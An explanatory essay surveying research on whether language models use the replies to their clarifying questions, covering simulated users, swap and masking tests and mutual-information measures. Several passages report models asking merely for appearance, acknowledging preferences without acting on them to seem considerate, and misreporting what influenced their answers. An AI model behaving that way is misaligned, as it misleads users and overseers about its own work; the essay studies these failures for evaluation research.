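# Do language models use the answers to their own clarifying questions?

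## What does it mean for a model to use an answer it asked for?

A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually answers a request straight away, but sometimes it asks a question first. Suppose a user wants a packing list for a week in Oslo, the model asks which month the trip is in, and the user says July. If the model then includes a heavy winter coat, it probably hasn't used the user's answer.

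The question was sensible, since lists for Oslo in January and July should differ a good deal. But the user took the trouble to answer and still got a list suited to January.

The model's question about the month is a clarifying question, meaning one that a model asks the user, before or during a task, about what the user wants or about a missing fact. The user's answer ("July") is the reply, and what the model says or does next is the output. Here the output is a list, but for an agent, a model that operates software on someone's behalf, it could be an email or a hotel booking. Chatbots also ask other kinds of questions. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in four public collections of assistant conversations and found many that merely keep the exchange going, such as "Would you like me to continue?" With these, the model is requesting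 permission to go on, not information missing from the user's request.

A model uses a reply when its output depends on that reply, so that a relevantly different reply would have led to a suitably different output. Both adverbs matter. "The second week of July" in place of "July" should change almost nothing. "January" should change a lot, and in the direction of the coat; a model that met "January" with beachwear would be sensitive to the reply without using it. (Researchers can check for this by rerunning a conversation with another reply, and formal measures exist.)

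A request is underspecified when it lacks information needed to determine the right output. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely for puzzles with a known set of possibilities. If the right answer is the same in every possibility that fits what the user has said so far, nothing is missing. If it varies, the request is underspecified, and the degree is *k*, the smallest number of further facts that will settle the answer whatever those facts turn out to be. For example, if a hidden animal can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, *k* is 3, because in the worst case the model must ask about gills, eggs and feathers. But if the animal has gills, it must be the shark, and the model doesn't need to ask about eggs or feathers. A reply can therefore also have an effect by removing the need for later questions.

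In *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), whether a question is needed depends on the model as well as the request. One of the paper's prompts says that a model should ask only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give. By that standard, a model that can give only one packing list for Oslo has no reason to ask about the month of travel, even if the request leaves it out.

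### From the gap to the output

The missing month can improve the list only if the model identifies the gap, asks about it, receives a reply and changes its output because of that reply. Any of these steps can fail. Each kind of failure leaves different evidence, and some can be detected only by looking beyond the conversation.

A model that never notices the gap writes a list at once, probably a vague one for all seasons, and a model that notices but doesn't ask may write exactly the same list. To distinguish the two cases, Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models the same factual questions with two different tasks. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of them. When simply asked to answer, they nearly always answered, and even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did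 so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The recognition rates somewhat overstate the models' ability to detect ambiguity, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models were also old, and included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 12 older models scored under 10% on a test of asking clarifying questions, but GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%, and how models use the replies matters more as they ask more often.

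A model can also ask about the wrong thing. If it asks about luggage size, the month is still missing after the user replies. The conversation then contains a question, a reply and a bad list, as in the original Oslo case, so telling the two apart requires checking what the model asked.

The user may not give a usable reply, because they have not fixed the dates or because they answer something else. The model is hardly at fault in that case, and it could reasonably state an assumption or pack for both seasons. In most studies the reply comes from a simulator, a second language model that plays the user and has information hidden from the model under test. Researchers use simulators to run many conversations under repeatable conditions, but this makes the conversations less realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared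 31 simulators with 451 real people on customer-service tasks and found the simulators too cooperative and too uniform.

In the coat example, the model asked the right question, got a clear reply and produced an output that does not fit it. A model can fail this way by ignoring "July" altogether or by acting on it badly, such as by packing four swimsuits and no rain jacket. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for agents that carry out tasks in a web browser for simulated users. For each requirement that an agent failed to meet, it records whether the user never raised it, the agent never acted on it, or the agent acted on it but got it wrong. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent acted on what the user had asked for but got it wrong. This figure covers requirements from the opening request as well as from replies, so it is not a rate of misused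 replies, but it does suggest that a bad output is weak evidence that the agent ignored anything.

### Why a model might ask

The simplest account is that the model asks for information it lacks and uses the answer. If so, it asks about the month when the request leaves it out, doesn't ask when the request says "Oslo in July", and writes different lists for July and January.

A less flattering account is habitual asking, in which the model asks because of the form of the conversation rather than a need for the reply. Travel requests look like something a helpful assistant would follow up with a question, and training can reward the question whether or not the model uses the answer. People also ask out of habit. *On asking* (Flamini, 2026) discusses a survey by the philosopher Lani Watson in which a teacher mutters "how are you" to a disliked colleague, with no interest in how he is. Only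 38% of respondents counted that as a question, compared with 95% for a teacher who wonders aloud how many countries there are.

Habitual asking predicts redundant questions, whose reply is already in the request or the conversation. The user writes "Oslo in July" and the model still asks when the trip is. It also predicts that asking will come and go with wording that has no bearing on what is missing. *HumanAgencyBench* reports something of the sort for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 67% on asking clarifying questions until the researchers changed the prompts. Almost any addition lowered the score, including a word limit or an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. A word limit does not supply a missing fact. (It might hint that the user wants a quick answer, so the case isn't clean.)

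A model could ask a question purely from habit and still use the reply, because a language model produces its output from the whole conversation so far. If the user says "July", the model can suggest summer clothes whether or not it asked for the month.

On the remaining account, the model asks in order to get information but fails to use the reply in its output. It asks about the month because the month matters, but a strong association between Norway and cold outweighs the user's one-word reply, or the reply gets lost among many others. Huang and colleagues provide decent evidence that this type of failure can occur even when habit plays no part. They gave different models the same record of questions and replies from finished games of Twenty Questions and had each model name the hidden object. Stronger models identified it more reliably. Because the models hadn't asked the questions themselves,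 a habit of asking can't explain their failures.

| Account | The request already says "July" | The user replies "January" instead of "July" |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the information and uses it | No question about the month | A suitably different list |
| Asks out of habit | Often asks anyway | The list may or may not change |
| Seeks the information but fails to carry it over | No question about the month | Much the same list, or the wrong changes |

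A model that ignores a reply may therefore have asked out of habit, or it may have failed to carry the reply over into its later work. These explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed the detail from 500 software problems reported on GitHub and let coding agents question a simulated user who had the full description. One agent, Qwen 3 Coder, would ask which files needed changing, receive their names, and then search the code until it found the same files itself. The researchers suggest that it was following a set protocol for problems of this type. If so, the question could have been a routine step with no further purpose, but the agent could equally have had a use for the file names and been unable to depart from its routine to act on them. The prompt in this experiment also required the agents to consult the user, so the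 agent may have asked only because it was told to.

The useful evidence for resolving this is whether a model stops asking once it has the information, and whether its questions concern things that would change the output. More transcripts of ignored replies would not settle it. A model that overlooks facts in a long conversation may ask for the month again because it missed the first mention, which would look like habit. Testing whether it asks for information already given in a one-line request makes that explanation less plausible, because there is little to overlook.

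### Using a reply without wanting to know

"Notice", "seek" and "use" are shorthand for patterns in what a model does under different conditions, and nothing so far requires a model to want anything.

Philosophers usually require more than use. On John Searle's view, which Flamini develops, a sincere question expresses the speaker's desire for the addressee to answer. Flamini adds that the speaker is typically in an inquiring state of mind, such as curiosity, or hopes to put someone else into one. Another case from Watson's survey shows how these states of mind differ from use. A vegetarian looks up butchers in Edinburgh for a friend and notes down the location, though she has no interest in the information herself. Flamini argues that she is still wondering where the butchers are, on her friend's behalf. Whether or not she is, she uses the answer, because she would have written down a different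 address if the search had returned one. People can also want an answer and fail to use it, as when someone badly wants to know when a train leaves, hears the time, and still turns up late.

Researchers disagree about how much calling a language model curious should imply. Borah and colleagues use "model curiosity" to describe observable behaviour and explicitly attribute no psychological state to the model. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues for reserving "curiosity" for systems that keep a predictive model of what they are investigating, improve it through interaction and use it to choose their actions. Using a reply requires less than that. A model that replaces the coat with a rain jacket after the user answers "July" has used the reply, regardless of its internal process, and the change doesn't show whether the model wanted to know.

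### When the missing information is a preference

A winter coat is clearly wrong for July, but it is harder to check from outside whether a model has used an answer about preferences or values. Suppose a user wants help choosing a care home for a parent, and the model asks whether being near the family matters more than the quality of the medical care. The user says it does. The model calls this completely understandable, then recommends the home it would have recommended anyway. That recommendation may be defensible, and no outside fact shows that the model didn't use the answer.

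The model also can't easily get the information elsewhere. *PrefDisco* (2025) describes a user's preferences as values on different attributes of an answer, weighted by how much each attribute matters. It defines them separately for each problem because the same person can want different things in different situations. The model asks about an attribute, refines its estimate from the reply, and finally answers based on the estimate. If it doesn't use the estimate when it answers, the answer won't be fitted to that user. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) treats accurate elicitation of preferences as a prerequisite for pluralistic alignment, which means making AI systems adapt to people with differing values. A system that asks everyone what they value and then gives them all the same advice would not achieve this.

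A model could look considerate by acknowledging a preference without acting on it. *PairPref* (2026), which tests how assistants handle preferences already in memory, is designed to separate the two. One of its candidate answers departs from the user's preference and says so, another departs from it without saying so, and both may recommend the same action. Similarly, a kind sentence about the family isn't evidence that the family affected the choice of care home.

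Asking a question probably also makes users like the model more. In *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017) found in three studies of live conversations that people who ask more questions, especially follow-up questions, are better liked, and that people told to ask more seem more responsive. (A later audit, reported in *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"*, found minor reporting errors and upheld all the conclusions.) These studies looked at people talking to people, so the result may not extend to chatbots. If it does, a model can make itself better liked by asking what someone values, even when the reply doesn't change anything it does next.

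## Why do correct results and satisfied users not settle the matter?

If the user says "July" and gets a good summer packing list, the model may still not have used the reply. A model that assumes tourists visit Oslo in summer would have written the same list without it. The user's approval is also weak evidence that the model used the reply, because people may like an assistant more for having asked.

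### Running the task with and without the reply

A common way to score a clarifying question is to run the task twice, once with the reply and once without, and credit the question with any improvement. *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples* (Toles, Huang and Yu, 2025) calls this pragmatic evaluation and applies it to trivia questions that take several facts to answer. One of the questions is when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. To answer it, a model needs to know that the composer is Terry Riley and that he was born on June 24, 1935.

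The researchers delete one of the needed facts at random and hand the item to three separate models. The asker reads what is left and writes a question. The answerer responds with a single fact, chosen from a pool that holds the needed facts and about 40 irrelevant ones. The solver then attempts the trivia question with that fact added to the incomplete text. The result is a percentage called recovery:

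recovery = 100 × (score with the reply − score without it) / (score with all the facts − score without it)

Recovery is 0 if the reply doesn't help and 100 if it helps as much as restoring the deleted fact. When one of the researchers wrote the questions for 400 items, the solver's score rose from 53.0 to 68.8. The solver scored 71.7 with every fact in place, so recovery was 84.4%. Questions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, recovered 46.2% on those items and 41.7% on the full set of 7,404.

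A dummy asker that only repeated the trivia question recovered 22.5% on the full set, more than half of GPT-4o's figure. The researchers suspect that the answerer is more likely to give facts that share keywords with its input. So a positive recovery doesn't even show that the asker identified what was missing.

More importantly, the asker never sees the reply. GPT-4o's 41.7% measures how much its questions helped Flan-T5-Base, the small model that served as the solver. GPT-4o would have scored the same even if it could not use a reply. The score also depends on which model receives the information. When Toles and colleagues kept the human questions and replaced the solver, recovery ranged from 84.4% with Flan-T5-Base down to 62.0% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o had less to recover, probably because it had memorized much of Wikipedia. Deleting a fact lowered its performance by 9.2 points, compared with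 18.7 for Flan-T5-Base.

A small model that the researchers trained to ask questions obtained the deleted fact more often than GPT-4o did (189 times against 145, out of 400) but improved fewer of the solver's answers (72 against 80). Only about 28% of the items had an available fact that could raise the solver's score, so an unchanged score on the others doesn't show that the solver ignored what it was told.

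If the same model asks the question and solves the task, the comparison gets closer to measuring use, because the improvement depends on what that model does with the reply. But the comparison still averages over many tasks, so it doesn't identify which correct outputs needed the reply.

### Right answers that didn't need the reply

Many correct results may not have depended on the answers to the model's questions. Huang and colleagues checked this on MediQ, a medical benchmark on which a model can question a simulated patient before picking an answer from a list. They gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model only the opening description of each case and did not let it ask questions.

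| Set of cases | Correct from the opening description | Correct from the full record |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | 69% | 91% |
| MedQA, development set | 60% | 88% |
| MedQA, test set | 58% | 86% |

A model with the same medical knowledge could ask ten sensible questions, discard every reply, and still get about 60–70% of the cases right. Only the remaining 22 to 28 points depend on the missing information. If it scored 75% on CRAFT-MD after a long conversation, that would sound respectable, but it would be only 6 points better than not having the conversation. (Huang and colleagues' own puzzles block this kind of guessing by pairing the same opening with each possible hidden answer in turn.)

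The opening description can also contain more information than a real patient's would. Benchmarks for diagnostic agents often take it from notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, compared such descriptions with ones rebuilt mainly from what the hospital recorded on arrival, such as the main complaint and vital signs. Four models, choosing among 50 groups of diagnoses, were right 25.4% of the time from the arrival information and 39.7% of the time from the benchmark-style summaries. Deleting the names of diagnoses from the texts didn't shrink the gap.

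Hindsight explains only part of that gap. The hospital data lack the history a doctor would have taken at the bedside, which could have supplied some of the extra detail, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper bound. But wherever the detail came from, a model that gets more of it in the opening text has less need to ask questions, so a correct diagnosis is weaker evidence that the model used a reply.

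A model can also be right by covering every reading of the request. Suppose the user says "July" and the model lists clothes for all four seasons. A checker looking for a rain jacket and light trousers will find both. Scoring rules that penalize extra material reduce this problem but don't remove it. Toles and colleagues score answers by word overlap using F1, which balances how much of the correct answer appears against how much of the given answer is correct. If the correct answer is "1935", then "1925 or 1935" still scores 0.5 out of 1. Hedging works less well for an agent that has to book one hotel for one set of dates.

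### Replies that real users wouldn't give

A simulated user may reveal more than the model asked for. Suppose the model is writing a packing list and asks about luggage, and the simulated user replies that it will be a cabin bag and that the trip is in July. The model can now write a good list even though it asked about the wrong thing. It has used the reply, but its question gets credit for information that a real user might not have volunteered. In the extreme case, the simulated user states the solution and the model only has to copy it.

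Benchmark designers know about this and restrict what the simulated user can reveal. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which tests whether agents can infer a user's preferences, the simulated user isn't given those preferences. The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reveals a hidden detail only if a question matches it, and otherwise says something like "I haven't decided yet".

Simulators seem to rarely leak the answer outright when researchers have instructed them carefully and then checked. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that 0.7% of simulated replies gave away the reference answer, not counting cases where the question already contained it. Leaks occurred in only 1.9% of the cases where clarification turned a wrong answer into a right one. Zhu and colleagues studied simulators that invent laboratory results for tests a patient never had. Telling these simulators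 the final diagnosis changed how strongly their results pointed to it by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Smaller lapses are more common. In an audit reported in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a simulated user told to give one detail at a time gave two or more in 20–31% of its replies. But only 1–3% of the details it gave were on topics the assistant hadn't asked about.

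Telling a model to act as if it doesn't know something may not fully work either. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure products, such as psyllium husk. When asked directly, the simulated respondents never claimed to know the products. Yet on a seven-point scale, they rated real products with a good record 0.32 points higher than invented products with similar names. Lee and colleagues suggest that the same leakage of knowledge could make simulated users unnaturally helpful to agents, but they didn't test conversations.

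Simulators can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving replies that don't match what the user wants. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) includes a small manual audit in which a simulator with 3 billion parameters gave a reply that fitted the user's hidden intent in one case out of eight, while one with 7 billion did so in all eight. A model that faithfully uses the weaker simulator's replies will tend to get the task wrong, which makes a good question look worthless.

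Even a simulator that reveals the right amount may not talk like a person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed (GPT-4o) and changed only the model playing the customer on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests such as returns. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A difference of that size between two agents could easily be mistaken for progress.

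They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer on 18 of the tasks, selected to cover a range of difficulty. On the tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On those where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Some of the first gap would probably appear in new simulated runs too, since five runs are few and the researchers chose tasks with extreme results, but that doesn't explain the second gap. The simulation's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points).

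The most relevant difference between real and simulated customers is how often they caused the failures. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. They attribute the difference to people's ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance. An agent that handles tidy simulated replies well has had little exposure to these problems.

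Zhou and colleagues also used τ-bench, but with a newer agent, which succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. This may be partly because simulated customers state their details at the start, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. If so, the agent has less need to ask questions, so the test is a poor measure of how it uses the replies.

The gap may be narrower in other kinds of work. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared coding sessions with real and simulated users and tried to pick out the real ones. They chose the simulated session 46% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This is decent evidence that the simulated users sounded real, but users who sound alike can still lead an agent to different results.

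### What a satisfied user shows

Asking real users avoids relying on a simulator, but their judgments often disagree with the automatic checks. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. (Completion and satisfaction also diverged in both directions for the browser agents that Li and colleagues tested, although simulated users supplied those ratings.) Some of the disagreement arises because the automatic check accepts only one final state of the database, but user approval and correctness are still different measures.

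Clarifying questions could affect approval by improving the output or by changing how carefully the user inspects it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested the second possibility in an experiment with 180 participants. Each participant used an assistant to work through three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away.

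Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, one part of the lock decision required installation within a week but left open whether participants would install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. The researchers assembled the recommendations from paragraphs that a language model had written in advance. If a participant had stated a preference, the paragraph for that part followed it. Otherwise, their software picked an option at random.

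One of the three recommendations met all the requirements, and each of the other two broke exactly one. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might get a recommendation for a lock that was suitable except for its two-week delivery time. Participants could catch the mistake by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
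|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Named the planted mistake when requesting changes | 38% | 30% | No |
| Later reported having noticed the mistake | 50% | 40% | No |
| "Understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
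| Satisfied with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |

The people who had answered questions checked less and accepted more, whether or not the recommendation was sound. Some of this is a benefit, since they asked for fewer changes on grounds of taste (11% of recommendations against 19%), presumably because the recommendations already fitted their tastes. But they also accepted more mistakes. It is less clear whether they were worse at detecting mistakes, because both measures of detection fell but neither drop was statistically significant. A larger study might settle this. Accepting a mistake also doesn't always mean missing it, since participants kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the problem.

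General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. Yet when Zheng and colleagues asked those who had answered questions whether doing so made them trust the final response more, 81% agreed at least somewhat. People's accounts of how a question affected them may therefore be unreliable.

Participants who answered questions were also more likely to accept a flawed recommendation when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was in a part it hadn't (43%). They named the mistake 23% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. Zheng and colleagues suggest that discussing something may make it feel settled, or that a paragraph that visibly follows one's own choice may look too well fitted to need checking. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the paragraphs on topics the assistant had raised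 were also the ones that followed the participant's choice.

The flawed recommendations in the experiment broke a requirement in the brief but always respected the preferences that participants had just stated, so the assistant in effect used every reply. The experiment therefore tests whether answering questions and getting a tailored response makes people less careful, not whether they would notice an ignored reply, such as a recommendation for professional installation right after they had chosen to do it themselves. Zheng and colleagues leave errors of that kind to future work.

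People might easily notice such an error because they have just made the choice, or they might overlook it because they feel understood. A study could test this by adding a third group who answer the questions and then get options picked at random. If this group were as satisfied as the people whose answers were used, satisfaction ratings would be useless as evidence that an assistant uses replies.

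## What test would show that the reply changed what the model did?

The most direct test is to change the user's reply and see whether the model's output changes with it. Suppose a user wants a packing list for Oslo, and the model asks which month they are going. A researcher copies the conversation up to that question, adds "January" to one copy and "July" to the other, and has the model continue each copy several times. If a winter coat consistently appears in the January lists but not in the July lists, the reply caused the change, because the conversations were otherwise identical.

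This is a swap test. It has four steps:

1. Run the conversation until the model asks its question, and save everything up to that point.
2. Write two replies that a real user might give and that call for different outputs.
3. Insert the first reply and let the model continue, many times over. Do the same with the second.
4. Record the feature of the output that should depend on the reply, such as whether the list includes a coat, and compare how often it occurs after each reply.

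The researcher saves the conversation because a model's responses vary from run to run. If every run started again from the request, the model might ask about luggage in one and the month in another, and the lists could differ because of the question rather than the reply. For an agent, the saved state has to include any files or bookings it has already changed. If the model asks a second question after the reply, the user's next answer must be consistent with the first, so someone who is going in January can't then choose a week in July.

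The two replies should also differ only in the fact under test. "July" and "January, and I hate being cold" make a bad pair, since the remark about the cold could lead the model to include the coat even if it ignored the month. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) studies users who correct themselves, but its rule for changing details would work here. A language model writes a false version of a detail, and a second model accepts it only if it replaces a single value and changes nothing else. Replacing "48" with "48 of her closest friends" fails because it adds information.

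### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure is the probability of a coat after "January" minus the probability of a coat after "July". With more than two replies, or more than two kinds of output, it helps to have one number for the whole comparison. The usual choice is the conditional mutual information between the reply and the output, given the history:

I(R;Y|H) = Σ_h p(h) Σ_r p(r|h) Σ_y p(y|h,r) log₂ [ p(y|h,r) / p(y|h) ]

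H is the saved conversation, including the model's question. R is the reply, and Y is the recorded feature of the output. Lowercase letters stand for particular values of these variables, and each Σ is a sum over all the values. The test's design fixes p(h), how often each conversation comes up, and p(r|h), how often each reply follows it. The model determines p(y|h,r), the probability of output y after reply r in conversation h. Averaging that probability over the replies gives p(y|h).

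The logarithm is positive when a reply makes an output more likely than average and negative when the reply makes it less likely. The total is never negative. It is 0 if the output has the same probabilities whatever the user says, and it can't exceed 1 bit when there are two equally likely replies. The total also measures how much someone who saw only the output would learn about the reply.

Suppose January and July are equally likely, and Y is simply whether the list includes a winter coat. Here are three imaginary models:

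| | Coat after "January" | Coat after "July" | Difference | Mutual information | Score if every trip is in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.71 bits | 95% |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.90 | 0.71 bits | 5% |
| Model C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 bits | 95% |

Averaged over the two replies, Model A includes a coat half the time, so if the reply is unknown, its output has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss. Knowing the reply reduces this to −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, so the reply accounts for about 0.71 bits. Model C's output has about 0.29 bits of uncertainty whether or not the reply is known, so the reply accounts for none of it.

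If every traveller in a benchmark is going in January, Models A and C both score 95%, and more January data won't separate them. Changing the reply to "July" will. A benchmark with equal numbers of January and July trips would also separate them, because Model C's score would fall to 50%, but such a benchmark in effect runs swaps.

The number of bits depends on how often the researcher inserts each reply. If 99% of the inserted replies were "January", Model A's score would drop from 0.71 bits to 0.04 without the model behaving any differently. So it is best to insert the replies equally often and also report the plain probabilities.

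Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, used the same quantity, which they call susceptibility, to study statements placed before a factual question, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz". They also score each statement with the formula's inner sum over y, which measures how far that statement moves the answer away from the average. In the one model they examined closely, questions about familiar people and places had lower susceptibility. If replies work the same way, a model that strongly associates Oslo with cold weather would change its answer less after the reply "July" when asked about Oslo than when asked about an obscure town.

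### Removing the reply instead

In a masking test, the researcher removes the reply or replaces it with a placeholder, then compares the model's output with its output after the real reply. This is easier to set up because nobody has to write a second reply. It also shows what would have happened if the user hadn't answered, which helps in deciding whether the question was worth asking.

Masking the reply can mislead as a test of use, though. Suppose that Models A and C each include a coat half the time when given no month. Masking the reply then changes both models' output by the same amount. If the masked output replaces the average over replies in the formula, both models score 0.71 bits, even though Model C's output depends on whether the user replied and not on which month the user named.

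Masking can also miss real dependence on the reply. A model that defaults to summer when it has no month will write the same list after "July" as after a placeholder, even though "January" would have produced a different list. A test that only masked "July" would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use replies.

Placeholders are also unlike real replies. A user asked which month they are travelling in rarely answers "No information found." The model may apologize, ask again or write a vague list because the message makes no sense, and these changes are weak evidence of how it treats real replies. Swapping "January" for "July" avoids this problem because both are ordinary answers.

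"No information found." is the actual placeholder in a training method from Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, which rewards an agent when a reply affects its next step. The method takes the next step that the agent actually took and compares its probability after the real reply with its probability after the placeholder. (Another training method, in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also removes replies, but it measures their value to a separate, frozen model and so doesn't test use by the model that asked.)

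Kong and colleagues tested whether the wording of the placeholder matters by trying a different phrase, random tokens and a repeated filler token. The average effect of masking stayed between 0.19 and 0.22, with no significant differences, which is decent evidence that one placeholder is about as good as another. They did not compare placeholders with a second plausible reply, which would show whether masking and swapping give the same result.

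They also prove that the reward equals I(R;Y|H) on average. However, the proof compares the output after the real reply with the average output over all the replies the user might have given, while the method compares it with the output after the placeholder. The placeholder must produce the same outputs as that average for the proof to apply. Otherwise the masking score is too high, as it was for Model C.

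### Ruling out other causes of a change

Some of the difference between two outputs is due to chance. Two of Model C's lists will disagree about the coat 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), whether both follow the same reply or one follows "January" and the other "July". A researcher who ran each reply once in 1,000 conversations would find about 95 changed outputs and could easily attribute them to the replies. To avoid this mistake, the researcher needs a resampling baseline, which is how much the output varies when the same reply is run again. Model A's baseline is also 9.5%, but its lists disagree 90.5% of the time after different replies.

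Small effects take many runs to detect. If the probability of a coat falls from 0.95 to 0.85, a test that records only the model's most likely output will miss the change, because a coat is still the most likely output. About 140 runs after each reply would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

When the output is free text, there may be no single feature to count. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) handles this by sampling many outputs for each of two inputs and measuring how similar the outputs are within and between the two groups. It then shuffles the group labels repeatedly. If the real grouping gives a larger gap than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A later paper, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), separates the size of the shift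 from its statistical significance. This matters because with enough runs, even a trivial shift will be statistically significant.

A model may also react to any change in wording, whatever the change means. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Switching the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing one sentence of each question changed it 14.1% of the time. These rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender.

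A swap test therefore needs a paraphrased reply that should change nothing, such as "We're off in July" in place of "July". If the coat appears or disappears as often with this paraphrase as it does when "July" becomes "January", the month isn't what matters. Yang and colleagues recommend that the paraphrase alter as much of the text as the real change does, since larger edits tend to have larger effects. When they applied this control to an earlier study of how medical models react to patients' gender and style of writing, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. But on a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies, a small gender bias was still clearly detectable with the control.

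One paraphrase may not be enough. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, gave a small Llama model two nearly identical questions about whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. The probability of "yes" was about 0.870 for one and 0.948 for the other. They propose comparing a new input with a set of harmless rewordings and counting it as different only if it is far from all of them. In the Oslo case, the probability of a coat after "January" would have to differ clearly from its probability after every version of "July". Each rewording also needs enough runs, or one of the estimates may land near the January figure by luck and hide a real difference.

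An irrelevant reply is another useful control. The user might answer the question about the month with "I'm flying from Manchester." If the model then drops the coat as often as it does after "July", it is probably reacting to getting a reply, whatever the reply says. Yang and colleagues use a similar control, putting a fixed, off-topic sentence before the prompt. An irrelevant reply can also serve as a more natural placeholder in the masking test, because real users sometimes answer the wrong question.

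None of these controls catches Model B, which packs a coat for July and leaves it out for January. Its mutual information is 0.71 bits, the same as Model A's, because the formula measures only how much the output changes, not whether the change makes sense. The researcher has to write down the expected direction before running the test and then check the sign of the difference. Yang and colleagues do this with regression, coding the two opposite edits as +1 and −1 and estimating how the output moves between them. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) offers a measure for cases with more than two possible answers. The researcher specifies what the answers should look like after the new information, and the score is how far the model's answers have moved towards that target.

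### Repeating the reply and acting on it

Suppose a model begins its list with "Here's what to pack for July!" after one reply and "Here's what to pack for January!" after the other, then gives the same list both times. If Y is the whole text, the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible, because the opening line reveals which reply the model received. That is higher than Model A's score for changing the coat, even though the opening line makes no difference to what the user packs.

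So Y should be the part of the output that matters to the user, such as the items on the list, the hotel dates in the booking system or the diagnosis. The researcher can delete the opening line before scoring or, better, check only the items. Measures based only on the next message are especially prone to this problem. An agent might say "Got it, July" and then book January three steps later, and a score like the one in *InfoPO* would count the acknowledgement but not the booking.

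Models give poor accounts of what influenced them, so asking a model whether the reply affected its output is an unreliable test, though a much easier one. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions together with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end by naming any information their answer relied on. To test whether a suggestion had mattered, they removed it and asked the question four more times. When a model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer at most once without it, and as not influential if the model repeated it three or four times.

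Nine of the eleven models credited the user in only 1–31% of the cases where the user's suggestion had mattered. The other two did so more often, but they also often credited the user when the suggestion hadn't mattered. GPT-5 mini credited the user in 71% of the cases where the suggestion had mattered and in 65% of those where it hadn't. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%.

Using only four reruns adds some noise to the labels. If a model would give the suggested answer half the time even without the suggestion, this rule calls the suggestion influential 31% of the time, non-influential 31% of the time, and undecided the rest of the time. That noise could hardly explain such low rates of acknowledgement.

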